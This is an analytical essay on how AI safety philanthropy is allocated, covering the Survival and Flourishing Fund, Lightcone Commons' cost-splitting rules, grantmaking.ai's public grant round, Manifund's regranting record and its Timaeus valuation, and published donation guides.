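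The track names don't reliably indicate which work gets funded. The fund acknowledged that evaluators in 2025 crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinctions became less meaningful. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. Even if the Freedom Track had supplied all of that money, it would still have given $2.17 million to applications that weren't aimed at freedom.

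Not all the money is for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies 89 recommended organizations based on a brief look at their websites, and puts 86% of the funding under AI. The 2025 list also includes groups working on biosecurity and on food supplies after a disaster.

### More applications than evaluators can read

Mowshowitz describes the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. More than 200 applications remained after the initial filter. The fund expects an evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, or nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to discussion. Mowshowitz spends longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and already knew many of the applicants. He still felt short of time and wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down".

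The money involved has grown faster than the number of evaluators. The fund planned for twelve evaluators in 2026, the same number as in 2025. If all of them took part, the average amount per evaluator rose from $2.9 million to $5.3 million. At 30 hours each, that is about $175,000 per hour of work. Two evaluators also advertised the round to their own audiences shortly before the deadline, which may have brought in more applications. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, told readers to apply as soon as possible, and Scott Alexander posted a calmer notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*.

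Some of the strain comes from the procedure. According to Mowshowitz, evaluators have to return to every application several times, often with little benefit, and do much of the work in small pieces spread over months. They also have to combine many conflicting considerations into a single estimate of a dollar's value, a problem he doesn't know how to solve. Better software and AI tools were already saving time by the end of the round.

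Stein-Perlman judged the same round more harshly. Mowshowitz agrees with the specific criticisms but remains positive overall. They disagree mainly about whether the round is still worth running in this form. Neither compares the round's grants with those a different method would have chosen from the same applications, so their accounts are better evidence of overload than of bad decisions.

Overloaded evaluators probably fall back on what they already know. After the 2025 round, Mowshowitz warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. An organization that an evaluator assessed last year has an advantage over a new one that would take several hours to assess. This weakens the case for the S-process, which is supposed to let an enthusiast notice what others have missed.

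### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons keeps the basic method but removes much of the compulsory work. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and can limit themselves to subjects they know. The platform has no tracks, and projects don't need a Speculation Grant to enter. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, estimates in *Lightcone Commons* that a new evaluator will need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours each round.

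Lightcone's staff first rate each application from one to five stars. Evaluators see these ratings, along with a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. The stars should save time, but they also give every evaluator the same first impression. A commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would direct much of the money. They could, if evaluators with hundreds of applications start with those rated five stars.

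Each funder on the platform submits an order of priorities instead of setting a single price for each grant. A funder might give to one project until it has $100,000, then divide money between two others. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

Suppose one funder has $3 million for the round and another has $1 million. The larger funder wants a project to receive $100,000, while the smaller one wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then covers the last $50,000 alone, so both pay $75,000 despite their different budgets.

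The rule settles who pays, which donors often struggle to agree on, but funders still have a reason to hide their interest. If the smaller funder pretended not to want the project, the larger would pay the whole $100,000. The smaller could add $50,000 later, so the project would still have $150,000 and the smaller funder would have saved $25,000. A funder could also pay a smaller share by bringing less money to the round and giving the rest away privately.

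Openness makes such tricks harder. By default, everyone on the platform can see an evaluator's priorities. If one funder changes a budget or an order at the end, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own grants. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. Habryka calls the splitting rule imperfect but good enough. They are confident partly because there are few participants, who mostly know one another and expect to meet again in the next round.

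No one can veto another funder's grant, but a funder who thinks a project is dangerous can write a criticism for the others to read. Once funders lock in their choices, they have two months to send the money, and Habryka bars anyone who misses the deadline from future rounds.

The platform's direct grantors play a similar role to speculators. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates $50,000 to the same project, $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. Grantors can therefore keep making grants if later rounds fund the projects they chose, but otherwise they run out of money unless a funder replenishes their budgets. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the cost of near misses, so that grantors don't avoid risky projects.

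### Fees and the first round

Funders pay fees of 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators on top of their grants, so a $100,000 grant costs $105,000. Large funders pay less. In a $20 million round, evaluators would share up to $400,000. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself, Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. If funders followed their recommendations for all the money, the seven would earn an average of about $57,000.

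This is good pay for 60 to 80 hours of work, and it could attract people who would never take a job at a foundation. Evaluators earn the same 2% whichever project gets the money, so the fee gives them no reason to favor one applicant over another. It does give them a reason to impress funders and to encourage funders to spend now rather than wait. Evaluators who cover a small, neglected subject will earn little, even if they cover it well.

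Several evaluators also have ties to organizations that might apply. Soares, MIRI's president, was a Main Track evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, when MIRI received $1.6 million. The Main Track contributed less than 3% of that, so the record shows no sign that his track favored MIRI. Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit, received $1.3 million in the same round. If a platform shows funders who recommended what, they can at least discount an evaluator's support for a close colleague.

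Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The tentative list was as follows:

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
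| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

Tallinn's condition gave the other funders a reason to commit. They offered at least $14.3 million, enough to meet it. Without Moskovitz, the lowest figures add up to $9.3 million, and Tallinn could have withdrawn. On those figures, if Moskovitz had pulled out, the round might have lost $15 million, three times his own contribution.

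At least $19 million of the $24.3 million on the list came from funders who were already paying for AI safety work by other means. Much of this money would probably have gone to the field without Lightcone Commons. The platform's effect therefore depends mostly on whether it helps these funders choose better projects, fund them sooner or avoid paying twice for the same work. It could also bring in new donors, but the size of the round doesn't show how much of the money is new.

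The two largest contributions may also rise and fall together. Shapira describes Tallinn as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic, and Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI companies' share prices could shrink both funders' budgets at once. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI development had stalled.

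By mid-November 2026, Lightcone had settled the first round's grants and posted a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. By then, the platform's own forecast had risen to about $45 million, more than twice the $20 million Habryka announced in the summer. Because funders were free to leave, the growth suggests that they liked what they saw before committing. It is too early to know how the projects will turn out.

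Applicants care more about speed. A commenter on the announcement worried that people would wait two to five months for a decision, depending on when they applied. Habryka replied that only the first round would have a fixed deadline and that later applicants would wait about two months on average. He hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027 and reduce the average wait to two or three weeks.

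### What funders see and outsiders don't

To join Lightcone Commons, a funder must think there is a substantial chance they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round. That excludes most individual donors. The table compares what eligible funders and excluded donors can learn.

| Information | Funder on the platform | Outside donor |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | All of them, before committing money | Only those that someone shares |
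| Evaluators' priorities | Visible by default | Only if the evaluator publishes them |
| Evaluators' reasons | Nearly all, with some debates recorded | Only what evaluators publish elsewhere |
| Other funders' plans | A simulation of how they would split each cost | Little or nothing before the grants |
| Final grants | The funder's own recommended grants, and how costs are shared | Those that participants make public |

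The simulation is especially useful for estimating displacement. A funder on the platform can see whether a project will probably get its money without that funder's help and, if so, move on to the next one. An outsider who gave to the same project in September 2026 might only have freed up money that the round would have supplied in October.

Funders with access to the information still need time to use it. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a funder who needs to decide which evaluators to trust, and 50 hours for one who wants to choose projects directly. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. Most of the time saved comes from relying on someone else's judgment, so a funder who picks the wrong evaluator can quickly make poor grants.

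Applicants can learn how much they received, but unlike funders, they cannot see evaluators' documents on the platform. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to give some positive or negative feedback to the groups they assess. Neither arrangement lets another donor read why a project failed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public results give outsiders more systematic information. They list each grant, its size and the track that recommended it, though the stated purpose is usually just "general support". The fund can also publish lists of further projects for other donors, because its evaluators' curves continue past the point where the budget runs out.

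Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that funders can choose whether to disclose their grants, and evaluators can choose whether to publish their priorities and how much of each recommendation the round filled. The evaluators' disclosures would be more useful to other donors. If an evaluator recommended $300,000 for a project and the round gave it $200,000, other donors would learn that someone who had read the application saw a good use for another $100,000.

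A donor who reads several evaluators' public lists may be getting fewer independent opinions than it seems. Mowshowitz and Soares have evaluated projects for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Lightcone's evaluators can read one another's views before finishing their own. Donors who rely on Mowshowitz's public guides also have an older list this year. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on December 1, is a shorter update on his top picks because he hadn't had time to revise the full guide.

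## Public listings of projects and open funding rounds

A public listing is a web page where a project describes its work and asks for money. Anyone can read one, including a donor with $5,000, who can't join Lightcone Commons. The website grantmaking.ai tries to gather these listings for the whole field. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described the planned site as a cross between GiveWell and Crunchbase, a database of startups. Two months later, in June 2026, the site opened its first grant round with $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi.

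Matt Brooks, the site's lead developer, expected billions of dollars in new funding for the field, partly from donors with no contacts in it. People mostly share information about good projects in private emails and chat channels, so each new donor has to repeat the same research. Brooks wanted someone with $500,000 to be able to quickly find about 15 projects on the site that still need money and that several people they trust think are excellent.

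### What a listing contains

The team starts a profile from public sources. The people behind the project can then claim it and add facts that only they know.

| Field | Main source | What it helps a donor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Funding need | Applicant | Size of the funding gap |
| Theory of impact | Applicant | Marginal value |
| Track record and references | Applicant and people who know the team | Whether the team can carry out the plan |
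| Runway | Applicant | How soon the project needs money |
| Applications to other funders | Applicant | Displacement |
| Endorsements and comments | Reviewers and other users | Whether informed outsiders agree with the applicant |

Alongside these facts, experienced reviewers publish their favorite projects and their reasons, and anyone can endorse or comment on a project. Brooks hoped this would eventually show which projects have broad support, which divide people and which nobody has noticed. People who kept writing good reviews would also build a public record, and might get their own budgets.

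One problem Brooks wanted to solve was out-of-date information, since donors often have to email a group to find out whether it still needs money. But listings also go out of date. In the first round, the organizers asked applicants to update their pages if they got money elsewhere before the round ended, and winners promised brief public updates every quarter. Losing applicants had no similar obligation after the round, so a donor who reads one of their pages in December still has to email the group to find out whether it needs money.

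### The $1 million round

The round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks thought large foundations struggle to evaluate grants of that size at a reasonable cost. The reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research company Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, the regrantor who leads the Falcon Fund. Applications opened on June 29, and the team aimed to make every decision by July 28.

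Manifund, which handled the payments, reported 581 applications. The organizers screened out 143, the reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the whole $1 million, an average of $30,303 each. About 5.7% of applications succeeded, close to the 6.4% in *ACX Grants Results 2025*, so the public format doesn't seem to have made funding easier to get.

After screening, 438 applications remained for three reviewers who also had other jobs. Reading each application once, at 20 minutes apiece, would take 146 hours, or about 49 hours per reviewer in one month if they split the work evenly. If all three read every application, each would need 146 hours.

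The round paid out quickly. By early August, the Manifund page for *grantmaking.ai*, the account that paid the grants, showed 18 payments worth $557,800 and another eight offers worth $239,650. The last seven grants had yet to appear, so the round probably took a little longer than planned, but it was months faster than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The recipients included a postdoctoral researcher working on ways to verify how companies train frontier AI ($50,000), a group growing the AI safety community in Argentina ($27,000) and a project filing freedom-of-information requests about catastrophic risks from AI ($20,000).

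According to notes on the account, the first six payments, worth $223,000, all followed a recommendation from Leech, and Kidd and Abramovitch both supported a later offer of $50,000 for making DNA synthesis safer. The wider public controlled at most a tenth of the budget, through money set aside for commenters to give away. In practice the round looks a lot like regranting with public applications, and all three reviewers have also been Manifund regrantors.

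### Whether the listings moved anyone else's money

The account received two deposits, of $285,000 and $715,000, which add up to exactly the $1 million Makiievskyi had promised. It's therefore very likely that none of the reported total came from anyone else. Other donors could have given to the listed projects directly, but Manifund's summary of the results has no figure for such gifts.

If all 33 winners were among the 91 projects that the reviewers endorsed, the round left 58 endorsed projects unfunded. Funding them at the average grant size would have taken another $1.8 million. Brooks wanted to offer new donors projects like these, which had passed a review and still needed money. If outside donors had funded most of them by the fall, that would be strong evidence that the site had changed where money goes.

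Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so projects left unfunded there get another chance at funding. A grant made this way would show the benefit of sharing applications between funders, but the public page might not have contributed to it.

Makiievskyi's view that money was more plentiful than great applicants suggests that many of the 33 winners would have found funding anyway. BlueDot and Abramovitch's Falcon Fund were open to many of the same people. If so, the round displaced a lot of other funding. For example, if two-thirds of the $1 million would have come from such sources, the round added about $333,000 to the winning projects and left other funders with $667,000 for their next choices.

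Following up the 58 unfunded projects would replace that guess with an estimate. The share that found money elsewhere within six months would roughly indicate how many of the funded projects would have found money without this funding. That estimate would probably be too low, since the reviewers presumably funded the projects they liked best, and other funders might have liked those too.

Brooks had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective published on August 14, the team mentioned "many ideas for the future" but warned that plans would take time. It had not announced a second round by November 1. This is only weak evidence that the first round disappointed anyone, because Lightcone Commons had opened in the meantime with far more money and received many of the same applications.

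### Objections to reviewing in public

When Brooks announced the plan in April, Chris Leong pointed out in a comment that giving every organization in the field a public profile could affect the whole field, and asked what analysis the team had done of the downsides. Brooks replied with a candid list of risks rather than the analysis Leong had asked for: poor reviews might help harmful projects get money, public criticism might hurt people, and applicants might learn to game the site or turn it into a popularity contest. He thought all of these were manageable with effort and iteration.

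Brooks also acknowledged that a clear map of the field could help people who want to attack it, and offered to leave out anyone who asked. The offer protects only organizations that know they have a profile, and the team may have built a profile without consulting the organization it describes. Removing a page later also doesn't remove the copies that other people have made.

The team became more cautious about making information public before the launch. In April, Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public. By June, applicants could keep some sensitive details private, and reviewers and funders could leave private comments that a donor could see only by contacting the team.

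I think the change was sensible, but it makes the public pages less informative than they look. If two of ten knowledgeable readers endorse a proposal publicly, and the other eight have doubts about the applicant that they share privately or not at all, a visitor sees two endorsements and no criticism. Brooks had considered using AI to screen negative comments, or showing them only to verified funders. The second option would protect applicants from mass criticism, but it would hide the warnings from small donors, who are the least able to find them elsewhere.

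Another commenter, Ethan Cole, worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on famous names. He suggested collecting everyone's first impression privately and comparing it with what they thought after reading the discussion. Brooks agreed, and said the team had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. As in the cascades described earlier, the 91 endorsements may therefore contain less independent evidence than if each reviewer had scored alone. Cole's suggestion would have been easy to implement, because the site already collected the scores and only had to delay showing them.

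The popularity problem is easier to limit in a funding round than on a permanent site. Three named people made most of the decisions in the round, so applicants gained little by asking friends for endorsements. A donor who later sorts the projects by number of endorsements can still be misled by this kind of support.

The volunteer who would quit a full-time job if funders together pledged enough to live on needed donors to be able to make their pledges conditional on each other's, and Makiievskyi confirmed that the site had no mechanism for this. Brooks suggested applying for the smallest amount that would allow the person to quit. That works up to the $50,000 limit. If a person needs $80,000, and two donors would each give $40,000 but only if the other does too, each may wait for the other and the person stays in the job.

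### Manifund's public proposals

Manifund has published funding proposals since 2023. Applicants post their plans and budgets, and regrantors and members of the public can comment, ask questions and donate.

The attention hasn't always brought much money. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* describes an early application that went viral on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Two regrantors split an investment in the applicant's startup, and "a handful of small donors" joined them.

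Manifund counts $7.05 million in donations for the first ten months of 2026, including $2.77 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The grants in its regranting records for January to June add up to about $840,000. If the total also includes Makiievskyi's $1 million, these three sources account for 65% of it, and everyone else gave about $2.4 million. That is a rough upper limit on what independent donors gave, because it includes whatever regrantors gave after June.

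The regranting records cover 201 projects since 2023 and itemize the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, which totaled $2.0 million. Half of these grants were for about $6,500 or less, and four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money. For the eight projects that received the most, the records give both the regrantors' share and the total raised. These totals appear to include only money raised through Manifund, since they leave out Lightcone Infrastructure's much larger grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

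| Project | From regrantors | Raised in total | From other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | $365,000 | $0 |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | $238,000 | $103,000 |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | $135,000 | $20,000 |
| Film about gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | $98,000 | $1,000 |
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
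| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |

Other donors supplied about $124,000 of the $1.24 million, or 10%. Most of that went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong and so already had an audience. Five of the eight projects raised nothing beyond the regrantors' money, to the nearest thousand dollars. The list ranks projects by what regrantors gave, so it would miss a project that raised a lot from the public but nothing from regrantors. Still, a public page with a well-known expert's endorsement doesn't seem to bring in much money from strangers.

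Regrantors sometimes found these projects without browsing the listings. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave Forethought $200,000, wrote that he had asked the group to apply, so the public proposal mostly recorded a decision that had begun in private.

The comments can still be more useful than an ordinary grant list, because some regrantors explain why a project lacks money. Nanda wrote that existing funders had missed the Asterisk fellowship, so its lack of funding wasn't a sign of a hidden problem. Lauren Mangla wrote that Lightcone tends to have a harder time raising money from the usual funders. Donors usually can't get such claims about displacement and adverse selection from outside. Other comments contain little more than praise.

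In one case, a listing clearly reached another funder. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of technical AI safety research, and Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000. Richardson reports in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then learned of the proposal from Manifund's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the foundation added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000.

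Unlike the grantmaking.ai round, this case has evidence of who the funder was and how the information reached them. It also shows that information can lead donors to give too much, since the project received more than the maximum it had asked for. The extra money was meant to pay for a polished report for policymakers, which never appeared, and Leech kept the surplus for the next year's edition. Nanda was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been a good one.

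### What regranting is supposed to add

Manifund tells its regrantors that good grants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to someone the regrantor knows but the big foundations don't. Manifund encourages these grants because its donors don't want to pay for work that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

Jesse Richardson, who worked at Manifund, named three grants that fit this description poorly. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI systems. The terms were so confidential that other donors could learn almost nothing from the listing. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the organization he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, said such grants tend to be large and to go from one very busy regrantor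 to a group that already has money.

Both regrantors who responded had reasonable replies. Hendrycks pointed out that his publication was only weeks old. Gleave said that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which would make his grant harder to replace than Richardson's criticism implies. But the three grants total $550,000, more than a tenth of everything regrantors have given. Forethought's $365,000, which came from five regrantors in a single month, resembles these grants in some ways. It was 18% of the money in the latest cycle, and Ethan Perez, another of Forethought's backers, already counted the group's work among the biggest influences on his own research.

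### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is its regrantors' $143,000 for Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values that money as if it had bought shares in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, the group it merged with, or $32 million:

growth = $32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

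At that rate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one investment more than pays for the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting so far.

The shares in this comparison are "impact equity", an imaginary claim on the credit for a project's achievements. Manifund assumes that donors in each year buy the same fraction of the project. If they bought 10% for $599,700 in 2023, all of Timaeus was worth $6 million. If they bought another 10% for $32 million in 2026, it was worth $320 million, 53 times as much.

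Even if one accepts the comparison, the result depends heavily on dilution and on how much credit Timaeus gets for the Resolution grant. In a real startup, each new round of investment shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus sold 10% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early donors would keep 0.9³, or 73%, of their original fraction, and their $143,000 would be worth $5.6 million. If it sold 20% each year, the figure would be $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. The two would be equal at about 12% a year. Manifund calls its 20% credit conservative, but if Timaeus deserves credit for less than about 14% of the grant, the claim fails even without dilution.

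The larger problem is that a grant from Coefficient is money for the recipient to spend, not a measure of what it has achieved. A startup investor can sell shares for a profit, while a donor to Timaeus gets only whatever reduction in risk the research brings about. Coefficient could also have spent its $160 million elsewhere, so the benefit of directing it to Resolution is the difference in value between Resolution's work and the next-best grant.

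The comparison with a startup also makes tiny early grants look better. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. If the $7,200 was all that Long raised that year, the same arithmetic gives more than 270-fold growth, five times the figure for Timaeus. Part of any such increase comes from growth in the whole field. Coefficient's AI giving is on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so an organization that kept a constant share of it would also show about sixfold growth.

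Richardson, who works at Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have got its later funding even without the regrants, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, said that the regrants let the team start months earlier. Hoogland was also "pretty sure" that they had helped with later fundraising, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Manifund likewise thinks that public comments from the regrantors Evan Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus get funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

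This case is a better argument for public listings than the 53-fold figure because it involves information that changed another funder's mind. The account comes from the grantee and the program, but someone could easily check it by asking that round's evaluators whether they had read the comments. Hubinger had also mentored Hoogland at MATS, so the effect may be partly due to a private connection that the listing made visible.

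A more careful estimate might assume that the $32 million credited to Timaeus does 20% more good than Coefficient's next-best use of it, a gain worth $6.4 million in ordinary Coefficient grants. If there was also a 10% chance that Timaeus would have failed to get this far without the regrants, their expected value is $640,000. Both percentages are invented, and the months saved would add some value. On these numbers, the regrants would be excellent, doing about 4.5 times as much good as their cost, while covering only an eighth of the regranting budget.

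Manifund also chose this case after seeing how it turned out. The most impressive of 201 projects tends to be the one whose value is most overestimated, because luck and generous assumptions help a project reach the top of the list. Manifund argues that giving depends on rare hits, so a few successes can prove the value of the program. This is partly right, because one grant that was really worth $7.6 million would justify the whole budget even if the other 200 projects had achieved nothing.

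The six success stories in Manifund's fundraising appeal involve about $740,000, or one-seventh of the money regrantors have given. One, Apollo Research, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund says much less in the appeal about the rest of the money. It had an AI model rank its past grants, but only to find the best ones. Scoring every grant, including the failures, would be more informative, as would comparing them with similar-sized grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in the same year.

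### Ranking projects by their early backers

GiveWiki, an earlier public listing, tried to base a ranking on cases like that of Timaeus. It gave donors credit for backing projects early if those projects later did well, and ranked new projects by their supporters' track records. Newcomers could then follow donors with good judgment without knowing who they were.

Such a ranking needs an independent way to decide which projects did well. If raising more money counts as success, the highest scores go to the people who are best at guessing what large funders will like. Donors who follow a high scorer can also raise that person's score further, because their donations help the person's next choices raise money.

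Another obstacle is that each donor backs few projects. If one early project in ten succeeds, a donor who picks nine at random has a 61% chance of backing at least one success. Manifund's 22 regrantors have backed 201 projects, or about nine each if divided evenly, so it would be hard to tell the skilled regrantors from the lucky ones by their successes alone. Manifund faces the same difficulty when it gives more money to regrantors who seem to be choosing well.

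### Testing whether listings move money

A listing site could test whether being listed helps projects raise money, using projects like the 58 that grantmaking.ai endorsed but didn't fund. It could publish a random half immediately and the rest three months later, then compare how much each half had raised by the time the second half appeared. Projects about to run out of money would need to be exempt from the delay.

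One round would probably be too small. Suppose 20% of the unpublished projects find money within three months, compared with 40% of the published ones. With 29 projects in each group, that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With three rounds of the same size, each group would have 87 projects, and the same difference would be almost three standard errors. If delaying pages seems unfair, the site could publish everything and randomize which projects appear at the top, or whether visitors see endorsements in the first few weeks.

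The experiment should exclude money from the anchor funder and from the reviewers' own funds, because the funder and reviewers would know about the projects anyway. The experimenters would also need to find out where the other donors' money came from. If a donor gives $10,000 to a published project instead of an unpublished one from the same round, the funding gap between the two groups grows by $20,000 although total funding has not changed. The site could have donors record their plans before they browse and report afterward which grants they dropped or reduced.

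Even a clear increase in donations wouldn't show that the money went to better projects. To find that out, reviewers would have to judge the results a year or two later, including those of projects that went ahead without funding. They should do this without knowing how much each project had raised since, or they might repeat the mistake in the Timaeus calculation.

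## Published recommendations and AI-generated evaluations

A donor who browses a public listing still has to choose among dozens or hundreds of projects. Some people publish shorter lists of groups they recommend.

From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing as "Larks" published a long yearly review of AI safety charities. The review covered each organization's research from the past year and compared its cash reserves with its budget. To guard against information cascades, Larks wrote the final donation decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds before decoding it.

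### How Mowshowitz's guides are made

The best-known recent guides come from Zvi Mowshowitz. He wrote the first, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), because after the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round he finally had good organizations to recommend to people who asked where to donate. The 2025 edition combines his findings from two rounds and adds some organizations that applied to neither. A companion website lets readers sort the list by mission, confidence or funding need.

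Mowshowitz gives each organization a confidence level of high, medium or low instead of ranking them. Low confidence often means only that he lacked time to investigate. He also rates how much money each organization could use. "Low" means that less than about $250,000 would probably cover the need, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means more. He uses "high" only if he is confident that the organization could use more money after the Survival and Flourishing Fund has paid its share.

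These ratings can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Mowshowitz gave a medium rating to the funding need of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. In 2025 he changed it to "None Right Now", because private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the project enough for the medium term. By the end of July 2026 the project was looking for $456,000, according to FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools.

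Readers also can't tell why an organization is missing. Mowshowitz leaves out groups if he thinks they are a poor use of the next dollar or that publishing his full opinion wouldn't help them. He also removes any group that asks to be left out, and he has never looked at some others. A donor who notices that a well-known group is missing therefore learns little, even though Mowshowitz may know something important about it.

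He is open about his conflicts of interest. Both guides begin with Balsa Research, his nonprofit, which seeks to repeal a US shipping law called the Jones Act. His blog comes second. His top pick in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a website that carries his writing. He also sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organization.

Some of his priorities depend on what he expects others to fund. In both rounds he gave less weight to training programs, partly because he thought other evaluators would favor them. Readers who copy this choice without checking that assumption could leave training programs underfunded. In 2025 he acknowledged the counterargument that money from AI company employees would soon make a larger talent pool more valuable.

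### What he tells donors to do

Mowshowitz tells readers to follow their own view of what would help, and not to fund a group he recommends if they think its policies are bad. He thinks people give best where they have local knowledge. If a donor knows that a project lacks money only because nobody has heard of it, adverse selection is much less of a worry and displacement is probably low.

He also wants donors to match their research to the size of the gift. Someone giving a large share of their savings should investigate properly, but the need for research shouldn't stop people from giving small amounts. For small donors, he prints his safest choices in bold. This is practical, but it encourages the copying he warns against elsewhere.

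He also tells donors to consider more than what their next dollar would fund. Suppose a group has $400,000 and needs $300,000 for valuable research and $200,000 for a mediocre conference. If it pays for the research first, donors see a $100,000 gap for the conference. If it pays for the conference first, they see a $100,000 gap for the research, which looks like a much better use of money. Donors who consider only the gap therefore give the group an incentive to put its best work at risk.

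The displacement formula doesn't capture this because it measures the value of one gift and leaves out how grantees will behave next year. Mowshowitz's remedy is to reward good past work and give trusted people money without conditions. Anonymous donors support his own writing this way. He also accepts modest overfunding because it spares a group some fundraising.

### Gifts that may have followed

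One commenter on the 2024 guide wanted to give to the AI Futures Project but couldn't find it, because Mowshowitz had listed it under the wrong name and left out the contact details. Mowshowitz then fixed the entry. Other commenters argued about whether a small research group he had listed understood basic mathematics, which is the kind of local knowledge he had asked for. None of them reported making a gift.

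Balsa's income rose after the first guide. In Mowshowitz's December 2026 update, Balsa reports $280,000 in grants and donations for 2025, compared with about $100,000 in a typical year. The increase let it hire a policy analyst in Washington. But Balsa doesn't say where the extra $180,000 came from, and a single donor who had never read the guide could have given it.

Fundraising totals have the same weakness. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors, excluding matching money. About 195 were new donors, who gave 38% of the total, or about $685,000. They may have given because of a guide, the matching offer or the book MIRI's leaders published in September 2025. MIRI could have learned a lot by asking them what prompted them to give.

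The most specific account comes from a reader of Benjamin Todd's 2024 article on funding gaps, who commented that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate sooner. The comment doesn't show which projects got the money.

Mowshowitz published no full guide in 2026, and Anthropic went public between December 2025 and December 2026, which changed donors' wealth. Comparing small donations to the listed groups in those two months therefore wouldn't isolate the guide's effect.

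### Giving What We Can's assessments

*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes how Giving What We Can assessed Longview's public fund. Giving What We Can's staff read Longview's public statements and some private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. They recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of their own Risks and Resilience Fund.

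Giving What We Can also recommended the Long-Term Future Fund that year, with serious reservations. Giving What We Can's staff had conflicts of interest, limited information and little direct expertise in the area, but knew of no clearly better option for donors. This advice is useful to donors choosing among public funds, but it is much weaker than an estimate of how much good a dollar would do.

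Giving What We Can chose which funds to evaluate partly by how popular they already were. It chose the Long-Term Future Fund over some alternatives because its own donors were already giving the most to that fund. It chose Longview partly because other organizations that advise donors often named it. This made sense with limited staff, but a good fund that few people had heard of would have been less likely to be evaluated.

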